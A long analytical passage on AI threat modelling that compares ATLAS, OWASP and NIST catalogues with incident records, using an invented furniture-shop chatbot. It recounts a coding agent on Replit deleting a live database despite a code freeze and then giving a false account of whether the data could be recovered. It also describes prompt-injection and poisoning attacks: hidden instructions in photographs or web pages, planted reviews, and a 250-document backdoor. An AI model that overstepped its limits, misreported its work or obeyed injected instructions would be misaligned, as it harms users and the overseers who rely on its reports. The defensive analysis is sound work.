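Companies that sell AI security, such as HiddenLayer, supply many of the case studies, and MITRE developed its September 2025 techniques for attacks on agents with Zenity, which sells security for agents. There is no reason to think these demonstrations are false, and a vendor often knows its area best. But this sourcing suggests a selection effect, because a company has a commercial reason to demonstrate attacks its product stops and much less reason to write up threats it sells no product for. The number of agent techniques may therefore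 be rising partly because more companies sell agent security.

The public catalogue may also leave out attacks that MITRE's partners know about. MITRE says it is building on its experience of running protected or anonymised threat reporting within its community, and a company may share an attack that way without wanting a public case study about it.

### How OWASP chooses ten risks

OWASP's list for ordinary web applications shows what a catalogue can achieve with a lot of data, and OWASP explains its method in detail. For *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), twelve named organisations and several anonymous ones donated test results covering more than 2.8 million applications. Most of the named donors sell security tests or tools.

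The donors reported how many applications they had tested and how many had at least one instance of a given weakness. They named the weaknesses using CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), MITRE's dictionary of software weakness types. OWASP counts an application with 4,000 instances of a weakness the same as one with four, because automated tools report every instance while human testers tend to report a repeated flaw once.

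OWASP's team then grouped the weaknesses into categories, by root cause where possible. For each category it considered how common the weaknesses are, how easy they are to exploit and how much damage they do, taking the last two from scores attached to CVE records. OWASP used the data to fill eight of the ten places on the list and gave the other two to risks that practitioners had chosen in a survey. According to the company Kapernikov, 221 people answered the survey.

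OWASP lets 221 opinions override 2.8 million test results because, in its words, examining the donated data is "essentially looking into the past". When researchers discover a new kind of vulnerability, they must work out how to test for it, and then toolmakers must automate the test and run it on many applications. That can take years, and some risks may never be testable on a large scale.

Software supply-chain failures, where the danger comes from components other people wrote, illustrate the problem. This category has the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. Survey respondents overwhelmingly voted it a top concern, and it is now third on the list.

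The limit of ten entries distorts the list in another way. The ten categories of 2025 contain 248 types of weakness, while MITRE's full dictionary has 968. To make room, OWASP also merges categories. Server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, was a separate category in the previous edition but is now part of "broken access control". A team that compared only the headings might think the threat had disappeared. Radboud University's *OWASP Top Ten*, a set of lecture slides, also lists three honourable mentions, one of which is AI-assisted coding.

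OWASP's lists for AI are based on much less data. When volunteers began the first list for language-model applications in 2023, nobody had test results from millions of chatbots. Nearly 500 people joined the project, wrote up 43 possible threats and voted in several rounds until ten remained. In the current edition, from August 2026, the community vote still counted for more than the incident data. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list for AI agents, dated 2026. It too depends mainly on the judgment of its contributors, more than a hundred researchers and practitioners. Both lists apply to the furniture shop's chatbot, since it runs on a language model and can pay refunds.

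For web applications, OWASP reports that on average 3.73% of tested applications had a weakness in the broken access control category. It has no such figure for "excessive agency", because nobody has tested a large sample of chatbots and counted how many have more power than they need. The order of the AI lists therefore reflects informed opinion. OWASP asks practitioners because they may well notice a new threat before any test can detect it. But they also read the same vendors' blogs and watch the same conference talks, so they could give more votes to a vividly demonstrated threat than to a dull and common mistake.

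### The attackers that researchers imagine

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, updated in March 2025, organises attacks from the published academic literature. It separates attacks on predictive AI, such as a model that scores transactions for fraud, from attacks on generative AI, and sorts each group by the stage at which the attacks occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, the main classes are evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it), poisoning (corrupting the training data) and attacks on privacy. For generative systems, it adds attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model disregard its instructions.

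A taxonomy like this gives a team precise terms, but it also reflects researchers' assumptions about what an attacker can access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tested those assumptions in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They asked whether outsiders could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs, and compared the answers with the assumptions in published papers on six well-studied attacks.

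All six attacks were possible against at least some of the respondents' systems, but the papers often assumed that the attacker had more access than is realistic. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders had access to their training data. An attacker could still plant material in public sources that a company collects data from, but companies tended to take either very little or a great deal of their data from such sources. At most about 11% of respondents were in the 10% to 30% range that most of the papers assumed.

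Evasion research had a similar problem. Only 4.1% of respondents' systems were open to attacks that require both seeing inside the model and sending it inputs, while 34.6% were open to attacks that require only sending inputs. In most papers on the second kind, the attack needed between 100 and 1,000 queries to the model, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Far more allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

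This last mismatch is less serious than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Grosse and colleagues report that about 29% of the systems allowed at least 100 queries. The finding about poisoning is stronger, because an attacker who can alter only 2% of the data cannot carry out an attack that needs 20%.

Grosse and colleagues recruited survey respondents through social media, personal contacts and professional groups, and 70 of the 271 left some questions unanswered. They also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The results therefore cover companies that built or adapted their own models in 2023, and offer little evidence about a shop that rents a language model and connects it to a refund tool.

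Later work suggests that attackers of language models need much less access than the older papers assumed. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could put a backdoor into a language model, and that this number hardly changed as the models and their training data grew. For the largest model they tested, 250 documents were a tiny fraction of 1% of the training data. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase, so more harmful behaviour may be harder to plant.

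Chatbots and agents also read text from strangers in normal use. In the exercises MITRE has recently added, researchers hid instructions in a PDF, a web page or the description of a software tool. None of these attacks required access to the model's training data or internals. So the criticism that researchers imagine overly powerful attackers applies less to these systems than to those in the survey.

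However, demonstrations can favor the attacker in other ways. The security company Backslash showed how a malicious web page could make the coding tool Cursor send out a user's passwords and keys, but Cursor asked the user for permission before running the harmful command. The attack succeeds only if the user agrees, and a staged demonstration gives little idea of how often real users would agree.

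### Failures without an attacker

The descriptions of all 16 tactics in ATLAS begin with the words "The adversary is". This suits the catalogue's purpose, but it means that an AI system's ordinary mistakes can be left out. ATLAS has one technique for discovering things that a language model tends to make up, such as the name of a nonexistent software package, and another for creating that package and filling it with malicious code. If a shop's chatbot invents a ninety-day returns policy and a customer loses the money she spent on a sofa, the model has made the same kind of error, but ATLAS has no entry for it because no adversary exploited it.

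OWASP's language-model list doesn't limit threats to deliberate attacks. Its entry on excessive agency also covers accidents, such as a chatbot cancelling forty genuine orders because an employee asked it an ambiguous question.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is much broader than either. Its compilers extracted risks from existing frameworks and sorted them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The repository's causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Its domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject, such as discrimination, misinformation or privacy. A team can therefore look up unintentional harms that AI systems cause after deployment and find many that ATLAS leaves out.

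The repository has its own selection effects. Its entries come from frameworks, whose writers read each other's work. Many of the 1,725 entries are different wordings of the same idea, so a risk with forty entries may be widely written about without being common in practice. A failure that no framework mentions will be missing, however often it happens.

Its entries are also far less detailed than those in ATLAS. They usually consist of a name and a short passage from the original framework, with no sequence of steps and no linked defence. The shop would learn from the repository that AI systems can give people false information. It would still have to work out that its chatbot might misstate the returns policy, that the customer would rely on the answer, and that the monitoring software would not detect the error.

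## Building a threat model by each method

To turn a catalogue entry or an incident record into a threat for the furniture shop's threat model, someone has to work out how what it describes could happen to the shop's chatbot. The two methods leave different parts of that work to the analyst.

For this example, the shop has given its chatbot more to do. It now reads messages and photographs from customers, looks up passages in a store of company documents and customer reviews, pays refunds and edits the order database. An edit can cancel an order, change its contents or send it to a new address. Customers reach the chatbot through the website, and clerks also use it for jobs such as clearing out duplicate orders.

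### The diagram and the assumptions

Either method can begin with a data flow diagram, which is made up of outside parties, processes, data stores and the flows of data between them. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, describes how analysts who use STRIDE draw one.

The shop's diagram has 14 elements. Three are outside parties (customers, clerks and a payment company), one is a process (the assistant), and two are data stores, one for documents and one for orders. The other eight are data flows: messages from customers, messages from clerks, the assistant's answers to each group, passages from the documents, orders read, orders changed, and refund instructions to the payment company.

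The analyst also writes down assumptions to use later when deciding which threats to drop. Here, the analyst assumes that the assistant is the shop's only AI agent and cannot run code or browse the web. It signs in to the order database with a single account that can open and change any order. The shop rents the underlying model from another company and does no training itself. If an assumption is false, part of the threat model will be wrong.

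### Working through a catalogue

The taxonomy-driven analyst picks OWASP's list for AI agents because the assistant can act as well as talk. For each of the ten entries, the analyst identifies the conditions a system must meet for the threat to arise, then checks whether the assistant meets them. The conditions in this table follow Kumar and colleagues' rules for matching records in their Agent Incident Registry to the same list.

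| OWASP entry | Condition | Does the assistant meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text can redirect the agent | Yes: messages, photographs and reviews all reach the model |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent can do harm with tools it has permission to use | Yes: refunds and order changes |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Someone can abuse the agent's credentials or permissions | Yes: one account opens every customer's orders |
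| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A model, package or plugin could be hostile or compromised | Possibly: the shop cannot inspect the model it rents |
| Unexpected code execution | Code or commands can run where they should not | No |
| Memory and context poisoning | Someone can corrupt stored text that the agent reads later | Yes: any customer can post a review |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone can alter messages between agents | No: there is only one agent |
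| Cascading failures | A fault can spread beyond where it began | Yes: the warehouse acts on changed orders |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person may act on the agent's wrong or deceptive output | Yes: customers rely on its advice about returns |
| Rogue agents | The agent may act harmfully outside its intended role | Unclear |

The analyst drops two entries and can point to the assumption behind each decision. The entry about code would apply, though, if the assistant edited orders by writing its own database commands instead of calling a few fixed functions. The diagram looks the same in both cases, so the analyst has to check with the engineer who built the connection.

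The analyst cannot settle the entry on rogue agents by making an assumption. The analyst treats it as part of tool misuse, where the same controls would help, rather than writing down a vague threat that nobody can act on. Such overlaps are common. Kumar and colleagues used 964 labels to match 451 incident records to the list, or just over two per record.

ATLAS describes attacks in more detail, so the analyst also checks a few of its techniques. RAG poisoning stays on the list because the assistant searches customer reviews. The analyst drops training data poisoning because it is a problem for the model's supplier rather than the shop. Attackers can publish malicious packages under names that models tend to invent, but the analyst drops this threat because nobody installs software on the assistant's advice. A patient customer could probably extract the system prompt, but the analyst reads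 the prompt, finds nothing secret in it and drops that threat too.

An analyst can also discard too many threats. *Threat Modeling AI Across LLMs and Autonomous Agents*, a guide by SecureFlag, which sells threat-modeling software, advises that hidden instructions in the material an agent reads need treatment only if the agent can send data out. The shop's assistant has no email or web access, so a team following this advice might ignore instructions hidden in photographs. But such an instruction could make the assistant pay a refund. The advice covers only data theft, and the analyst needs to consider every harmful action the agent can take.

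After merging the overlaps, the analyst writes up six threats.

| Threat | Path | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund | A customer hides an instruction in a photograph, and the assistant obeys it | The shop loses the money | Ordinary software checks each refund against the order and sends large ones to a clerk |
| False policy | A fraudster posts a review that reads like shop policy, and the assistant retrieves it | The shop pays bad refunds until someone finds the review | Keep reviews out of the store the assistant searches for policy |
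| Exposed address | Someone types another customer's order number, and the assistant reads out the details | A stranger learns where the customer lives | Let the assistant open only the signed-in customer's orders |
| Wrong advice | The assistant invents a longer returns period | A customer misses the real deadline | Show the policy's own text beside the answer |
| Wrong cancellations | A clerk asks the assistant to clear duplicates, and it cancels genuine orders | Customers wait weeks for their furniture | A clerk approves the list before anything changes |
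| Altered model | The supplier's new version behaves differently, or someone has tampered with it | Any of the above | Test each new version before using it |

The kinds of threat came from the catalogue, but the analyst had to fill in nearly everything in the last three columns. OWASP's entry on tool misuse does not mention duplicate orders, and a less inventive analyst might have thought only of refunds.

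### Working back from an incident

An incident-driven analyst starts by searching for incidents the shop could learn from. Searching by function, for customer-service chatbots, turns up one in which an attacker persuaded a support chatbot to hand over someone's account, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about wrong advice on bereavement fares. The analyst can also search by setting, such as online shops or businesses that handle payments.

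Searching for incidents in which the system could change or delete live data may be the most productive approach, but it is also the hardest because few incident records cover permissions. The analyst can instead search for consequences, with words such as "deleted" or "cancelled", or use the Agent Incident Registry's label for failures without an attacker. The registry has 92 of these failures, 87 of which had consequences for a real party. They include destructive commands and agents publishing things nobody had asked them to publish.

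Software can help with searching, but it tends to find incidents on the same topic rather than incidents with the same cause. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that compares a developer's prompt with thousands of news reports in the AI Incident Database and displays the most similar ones. In the paper's invented example, a teacher building an essay-marking tool sees mostly articles about students who cheat. When real users worked on a classifier for toxic comments, the tool often showed them a report about bias in sentiment-detection software. Some saw at once that their classifier could be biased in the same way, while others passed over the report.

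Searching by access, the shop's analyst finds an incident involving a product that a furniture shop would have little reason to look up. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live production database, the kind that a working service depends on. No attacker was involved. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and the user had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes. Kumar and colleagues add that the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, as part of a coding task the user had given it.

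The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, later wrote that the agent had told him the data could not be restored, but that he then restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

The analyst now removes the details that made no difference to the event. Neither Replit nor writing software explains why the data was lost, so the event is still relevant to the shop, which doesn't use Replit and whose assistant doesn't write software. The analyst then checks the shop for each of the remaining details: an agent with the power to destroy live data, a prohibition that existed only as a written instruction, no human approval of individual commands, and a false statement about recovery.

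*Power over live data.* The Replit agent needed write access to the live database to delete it. The shop's assistant has no command for deleting the whole order database, but it can cancel any order, and nothing stops it from cancelling hundreds in a row.

Each January the shop stops all changes to orders for two days while staff count the stock. A manager adds this rule to the assistant's instructions, but the database still accepts changes. The shop has therefore been relying on a written prohibition, the same kind of barrier that failed at Replit, and nobody at the shop had thought of it as a risk.

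The assistant changes orders without asking anyone for approval. This is convenient and fairly safe when a customer wants to correct an address. The Replit agent, however, was working on a larger task that its user had delegated. The closest match at the shop is a clerk who asks the assistant to tidy up the whole order book.

The shop copies its database every night, but nobody has practised recovering from a copy, and restoring last night's would erase today's orders. Clerks might well ask the assistant whether cancelled orders can be recovered, and Lemkin's account is a good reason not to trust its answer.

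The analyst can now write the threat. During the January stock count, a clerk asks the assistant to clear out duplicates. The assistant ignores the line in its instructions and cancels genuine orders. The warehouse then releases the furniture to other buyers, and customers wait weeks. The main control is to remove the assistant's permission to change orders for those two days, so that the database rejects any change it attempts. The shop can also limit how many orders one request may change, and practice restoring cancelled orders.

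The incident shows that a written instruction was not enough, but it is not evidence that any of these controls would have worked. A person approving each command might have stopped the deletion or approved it out of habit. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to judge how well controls work.

The analyst has to judge how much detail to remove from an event. If the lesson applies only to coding agents on Replit, the shop will dismiss it. A lesson such as "AI agents can do damage" is too general to suggest a control. A useful rule is to stop removing detail once the analyst can check each remaining condition on the diagram or with an engineer.

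The analyst adapts the account takeover in the same way. The shop's assistant cannot change who controls an account, but it can change where an order goes, so an attacker might persuade it to send someone else's sofa to a new address. The analyst adds this threat and two others. An attacker could also persuade the assistant to grant undeserved refunds, and the assistant could give customers wrong advice, as happened in the Moffatt case.

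### The two lists side by side

| Threat | Found with the catalogues | Found with past incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserved refund | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong advice about returns | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine orders cancelled during a clean-up | Yes | Yes |
| False policy planted in a review | Yes | No |
| Another customer's address exposed | Yes | No |
| Altered or tampered model | Yes | No |
| Orders changed during the stock count | No | Yes |
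| Someone else's delivery redirected | No | Yes |

The taxonomy-driven analyst used the catalogues to find some threats that would have been hard to reach from the incidents, such as a planted review. None of the incidents in this example involves one, and a small shop is unlikely to think of it unprompted. The incident-driven analyst found a weakness in how the shop works: it relies on a written instruction to enforce the freeze during the stock count. OWASP's entry on tool misuse covers that failure in principle, and the taxonomy-driven analyst used it to find wrong cancellations, but nothing in the entry would lead someone to ask how the shop enforces a freeze.

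The analyst missed the redirected sofa for a different reason. It fits easily under "identity and privilege abuse", but the analyst thought of one example for that entry, the exposed address, and moved on. This mistake is easy to make with a checklist, because an entry looks finished once it has something written next to it.

The time needed for the catalogue work is easier to estimate, because the analyst knows at the start that there are ten entries and can stop after the tenth. In the study of STRIDE by Scandariato and colleagues, students found 1.8 valid threats per hour, not counting the time to write them up. At that rate, six threats would take a little over three hours. An incident search has no natural end, and the analyst often has to read the original reports, not just the summary, to find the mechanism of an event.

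Both methods require judgment, but at different points. The taxonomy-driven analyst decides whether a condition holds, then imagines a concrete path to harm. The incident-driven analyst already has a path and must decide whether the shop is similar enough to the system in the incident for it to apply. These lists come from an invented shop, so they cannot show which method finds more threats. Answering that question would require experiments with real analysts.

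### How much analysts miss when they use a checklist

Scandariato and colleagues observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the main part of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams on a digital newspaper publishing system from a research project with real publishers. These students had three lectures of two and a half hours, a supervised four-hour session and about ten days to finish. Two of the researchers then marked each reported threat as valid or invalid and counted the threats each team had overlooked.

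The average team spent a combined 25 hours, found 21 valid threats, reported about five invalid ones and missed 39. Results were similar when 16 more students analysed a version of the system with login and permission controls. Across both parts of the study, 19% to 24% of the reported threats were invalid, and the students missed 64% to 69% of the applicable threats.

The student teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the method's difficulty as easy or normal and had little idea how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they better understood what the task involved.

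Many of the errors came where the shop's analyst also had to use judgment. In the category with the most invalid threats, some were too vague or unrealistic to apply to the system. Others stayed on the list because the team had misread an assumption that should have ruled them out. The researchers found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and suspected that the number of threats had overwhelmed the teams. The teams' diagrams averaged 14 elements, about the size of the shop's. Working through every element would have produced 214 threats on average, so the teams used one example to represent all similar cases.

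This study measured how thoroughly people use a catalogue, not how much of the real danger the catalogue covers. The researchers counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in STRIDE's own checklists, so they would not have counted a threat that both the team and the checklists missed.

There is some evidence that the checklists helped. The 16 students wrote security requirements for logins and permissions before and after using STRIDE. At first, all four teams assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards they required hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted connections and sessions that expire. But they had also spent more time on the problem by then, and Scandariato and colleagues call these observations preliminary.

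The point at which a team considers risk can also change which threats it finds. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, an industrial case study, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared a technique that considers risk at the start with one that leaves it to the end. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether an attack was feasible. Those who left it to the end found more medium and low-priority threats and finished early. Teams using the same catalogue may therefore need to work in a different order depending on whether they want a long list of threats or the few most serious ones.

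### Whether a catalogue can replace expertise

Catalogues might be most useful to organisations without a security specialist, like the furniture shop. In *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) tested this idea with people who work in air traffic management and concluded that non-experts with a catalogue identified threats and controls of the same quality as those identified by security experts without one.

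Labunets's doctoral thesis details what appears to be the same experiment. Fifteen professionals from Italian companies each assessed a remotely operated control tower, where controllers watch the runway through cameras. Some had a catalogue of 32 threats written for air traffic, some had a general catalogue of 621 threats that ran to about 2,500 pages, and some had no catalogue. Two independent experts in air traffic security scored the quality of each person's threats from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). The number of threats would have been a poor measure of quality, since anyone with a catalogue could copy out a long list.

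| Participants | Number | Average score for threats |
|---|---|---|
| No security expertise, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.5 |
| Security expertise, no catalogue | 5 | 2.8 |
| Security expertise, with a catalogue | 4 | 4.1 |

The thesis supports a weaker conclusion than the paper. The difference between 2.5 and 2.8 was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, that is weak evidence that the groups were equal, and a separate equivalence test did not show that they were. Both scores fall between "poor" and "fair". The experiment had no group of non-experts working without a catalogue, so it cannot show whether or how much the catalogue helped non-experts.

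Security experts did much better with a catalogue than without one. This was the clearest result and was statistically significant, though it rests on nine people. A possible reason, based on interviews, is that experts used the catalogue to check for omissions and find the right terms, while non-experts used it for ideas and worried about finding their way around it. An expert who reads an entry on tool misuse can probably think of several ways it might happen, but the shop's owner may also need the catalogue to give an example.

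A good catalogue also does not guarantee that people will think about their own system. One assessor praised the best entry as "the only one to have a threat relating to ATM" (air traffic management). That threat was aircraft coming too close together, and preventing this is surely one of a control tower's main purposes.

The length of the catalogue may matter less than expected. In an earlier experiment described in the thesis, 18 students worked in pairs to identify threats to the same control tower, using either the short specialised catalogue or the long general one. The two groups' threats scored about the same, though the students considered the specialised catalogue more useful.

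### Whether seeing past incidents helps

The *Farsight* study comes closest to comparing the two methods. Its 42 participants worked at Google and had experience writing prompts for language models, and half were software engineers. Each first listed harms that an email-shortening tool might cause, then worked on the toxic-comment classifier with one of three aids. Finally, they listed harms for an article summariser with no aid, so that the researchers could test whether they had learned to foresee more harms on their own.

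Fourteen people used the full version of Farsight, which shows relevant incidents, uses a language model to suggest possible uses and harms, and lets people build these into a diagram. Another 14 used a simpler version without the diagram. The rest used a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions for anticipating harm with a taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm.

People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms in the final task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. Those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer, which the researchers attributed to three people whose counts fell, possibly because the guide had tired them.

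The incidents may have had little to do with this result, so it doesn't necessarily show that incidents work better than taxonomies. Participants rated Farsight's incident panel lower than its other features. Some said the incidents were not very relevant to their prompts, and some disliked having to read outside articles. Participants said they had learned to think of a use, then of the people it affects, and then of how it might harm them. Farsight also includes a small taxonomy, which sorts uses into intended, high-stakes and malicious ones.

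A longer list of harms is not necessarily better. Seven people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the likelihood and severity of each harm. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the raters barely agreed with each other, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

*RiskRAG* (2025) tests another tool that draws on incidents. Developers often choose an AI model based on its model card, a short document that describes the model and sometimes its risks. RiskRAG looks for similar models' cards and for related events among 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model then turns these into a report that lists risks, links them to particular uses and suggests remedies. Risks that have already caused harm get higher priority.

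In the main experiment, 38 AI developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models for a realistic job, such as producing subtitles for broadcasts. Each person did this twice, once with a RiskRAG report and once with ordinary model cards. When explaining their choices, developers named more risks and remedies with RiskRAG, and designers named more risks. The improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading about the risks, whichever kind of report they had. That may be a good sign, since some participants wrote that past incidents had made them more cautious.

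This experiment can't isolate the effect of incidents either, because everyone read a short account of a relevant incident before making their final choice, even when they had only the ordinary cards. For the subtitles, the incident involved a speech recognition system that had invented violent language during pauses. RiskRAG's advantage must therefore come from something else in its reports, such as the larger number of risks, the suggested remedies, the layout or the additional incidents.

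### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments compares analysts given incident records with similar analysts given a catalogue, with everything else the same. The air traffic study compares using catalogues with using none, Farsight and RiskRAG mix incidents with machine-written suggestions, and *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares two versions of a single technique. None of them tests the step that mattered most in the Replit example, in which an analyst recognises that the conditions behind an event in an unrelated product also exist in their own.

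The systems that participants analysed also differ from the shop's assistant. Most were conventional software, or models that summarise, classify or transcribe. Farsight's participants considered a maths tutor that answers questions, but nobody analysed an agent that can spend money or change a company's records. A method that works well for a summariser might not help much with such an agent, because the analyst has to consider permissions and recovery as well as harmful outputs.

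All of these studies also evaluate a threat model by its length, experts' opinion of it or its match to a checklist, and none compares it with later failures. A direct test would give both groups the same deployed agent, set their lists aside for a year and then compare the lists with the failures that occurred. One organisation might have only two or three serious failures in that time, so researchers would need many organisations willing to disclose their failures. Researchers could get an answer sooner by giving analysts an agent as it was before a known failure and checking whether they foresee it, provided that the analysts had not already heard about the failure.

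## How well catalogues and recorded incidents match

Checking which recorded incidents a catalogue covers is one way to test it, and takes less work than running an experiment with analysts. Several research teams have tried this, and their results range from a perfect match to a poor one. Much of the difference comes from what they chose to count.

### Two measures of coverage

A catalogue can be compared with recorded incidents in two ways. *Incident coverage* is the share of recorded incidents that fit at least one catalogue entry. *Entry coverage* is the share of catalogue entries that have at least one recorded incident.

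Suppose the furniture shop has four failures on record. Its chatbot told a customer the wrong returns deadline, cancelled forty genuine orders, paid a refund to a thief who had hidden an instruction in a photograph, and gave a customer's address to a stranger who typed in her order number. The shop compares these with an invented catalogue of five attacks: hidden instructions, planted documents, theft of customer data, copying the model, and poisoning its training data. The refund matches hidden instructions and the address disclosure matches theft of customer data. Two of the four incidents therefore match an entry, so incident coverage is 50%. Two of the five entries match an incident, so entry coverage is 40%.

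Suppose someone now adds a sixth entry, "unreliable output". The wrong deadline fits this entry, and the cancelled orders also fit if it is read loosely. Incident coverage rises to 100% and entry coverage to 50%, but the shop is no better prepared, because wrong advice and wrong cancellations need different controls and the entry doesn't specify either.

The people who compile a catalogue can raise its score by widening its entries. Widening an entry never lowers either measure, because every incident that fitted before still fits. A catalogue whose only entry was "an AI system causes harm" would score 100% on both. A coverage figure therefore means little without knowing roughly how broad each entry is. One rough check is whether the same control would deal with most of the incidents under an entry.

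### Two results of 100%

The claim of complete coverage in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* does badly on this check. Hernan Huwyler's taxonomy sorts threats into nine domains with 53 sub-threats. He reviewed 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between May 30 and November 17, 2025, and classified all of them under it.

He put 81 of them under "misuse", 36 under "unreliable outputs" and seven under "supply chain", which leaves nine incidents for the other six domains. The first two domains account for 88% of the matches, and both are very broad. "Misuse" includes prompt injection, deepfakes, disinformation campaigns and employees' use of unapproved AI tools. The furniture shop could limit the damage from a prompt injection by capping refunds, but it would need a staff policy for unapproved tools, and no change to its chatbot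 would stop people making deepfakes.

Some incidents may also fit a domain without fitting any of its sub-threats. Huwyler's "unreliable outputs" domain covers illogical, invented or false outputs that arise without outside manipulation. He divides it into factual hallucination, invented sources, logical inconsistency, incorrect summaries and unsafe content. The forty cancelled orders arguably belong in this domain, but none of the five sub-threats describes an agent that takes a wrong action. Huwyler gives no incident counts for the sub-threats, so a reader can't tell how many incidents fitted only at the domain level, or how many of the 53 sub-threats had any incidents.

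Huwyler's account of the test is also inconsistent. The methods section describes incidents from 2019 to 2025, in which unreliable outputs and biases were the most common failures. The results cover less than six months of 2025, and in them misuse is by far the most common problem and bias is rare. Huwyler does not mention a second person checking the classification, and he had already used the same database to help decide which sub-threats to prioritise. The basic claim may well be true, but it is not much of an achievement, because most AI incidents involve either a person misusing a system or a system producing something wrong.

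Kumar and colleagues report a similar result, more cautiously, for OWASP's list of risks to AI agents. Of the 487 records in their Agent Incident Registry, they ruled 36 outside the list's scope, mostly perception and planning failures in autonomous machines that do not use generative AI. They gave each of the other 451 at least one OWASP label. The list therefore covers 93% of the whole registry, or 100% of the records they judged in scope.

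The mapping rules make it hard for a record to go unmatched. "Tool misuse" covers harm within an agent's permissions and "rogue agents" covers harm outside its intended role, so these two categories alone cover nearly every harmful thing an agent could do. The labels on 175 records came only from such rules, with no earlier judgment by a curator. Kumar and colleagues warn that complete coverage is not independent validation and offer the labels mainly for searching the registry, which seems the right use for them.

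A stricter test would fix the wording of the catalogue entries, then have two people independently label new incidents, with "none of these" as an option.

### Gaps that come from scope

Many incidents have no match in ATLAS because it describes the behaviour of attackers, and 92 of the registry's 487 records (19%) involve no attacker. Among the 184 records of realized harm, the share is 47% (87 records). The overall share is lower because the registry also includes 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, only five of which had consequences for a real party.

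Some of the 87 involve autonomous machines, which matter little to a team with a chatbot. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, the share is 34 of 81, or 42%. These figures describe what people have published and don't measure how often agents fail. Even so, a team that worked only from a list of attacks would have no entry for much of the recorded damage.

Benchmarks can be narrower still. Kumar and colleagues audited InjecAgent, a benchmark for testing agents against indirect prompt injection, where the malicious instruction arrives in material the agent reads. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 tools with 62 attacks, and in every case a tool returns text that contains an attacker's instruction. The registry sorts agents by twelve "surfaces", or kinds of deployment. In the audit, 434 cases resembled attacks on office assistants, 434 on browser agents and 186 on coding agents.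 None resembled attacks on the other nine surfaces, which include consumer chatbots like the furniture shop's.

The figure of three out of twelve depends partly on how the auditors translated test cases into deployments. InjecAgent runs on a generic agent framework, which is one of the twelve surfaces, but the auditors chose not to count it. They also audited only one benchmark, and others test different things. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, though Kumar and colleagues note that it too leaves out failures that nobody provokes. InjecAgent leaves out such failures however its cases are translated, because every case includes an attacker. To test for them, an evaluator would vary the agent's workload, its permissions and the state of its data without adding any malicious text. For example, the shop could fill a copy of its order book with genuine orders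 that look like duplicates and see which ones the chatbot cancels.

Companies also decide which flaws outsiders may report to them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among policies that addressed model theft, nine accepted reports of it and one refused them. For hallucinations, one accepted reports and six refused them. For jailbreaking, three accepted reports and eight refused them.

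Companies have reasons to exclude some AI failures from bug bounties. Google's policy notes that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Amazon sees "no clear application security impact" in some content problems. Bug bounties pay for flaws that someone can reproduce and an engineer can fix, and a chatbot's invention of a returns policy may not be reproducible or fixable.

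Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of these companies. Security weaknesses and lack of capability or robustness together made up 29% of the incidents. That figure overstates the match with the policies, because "lack of capability" includes ordinary mistakes that few companies would pay to hear about. Piao and colleagues put toxic content and false information at 47% of incidents, but the broader categories that contain them total only 41% in their own figures, so the true share is probably lower. They also say that this part of their work is less precise than the rest, but the mismatch is large enough to remain despite both problems.

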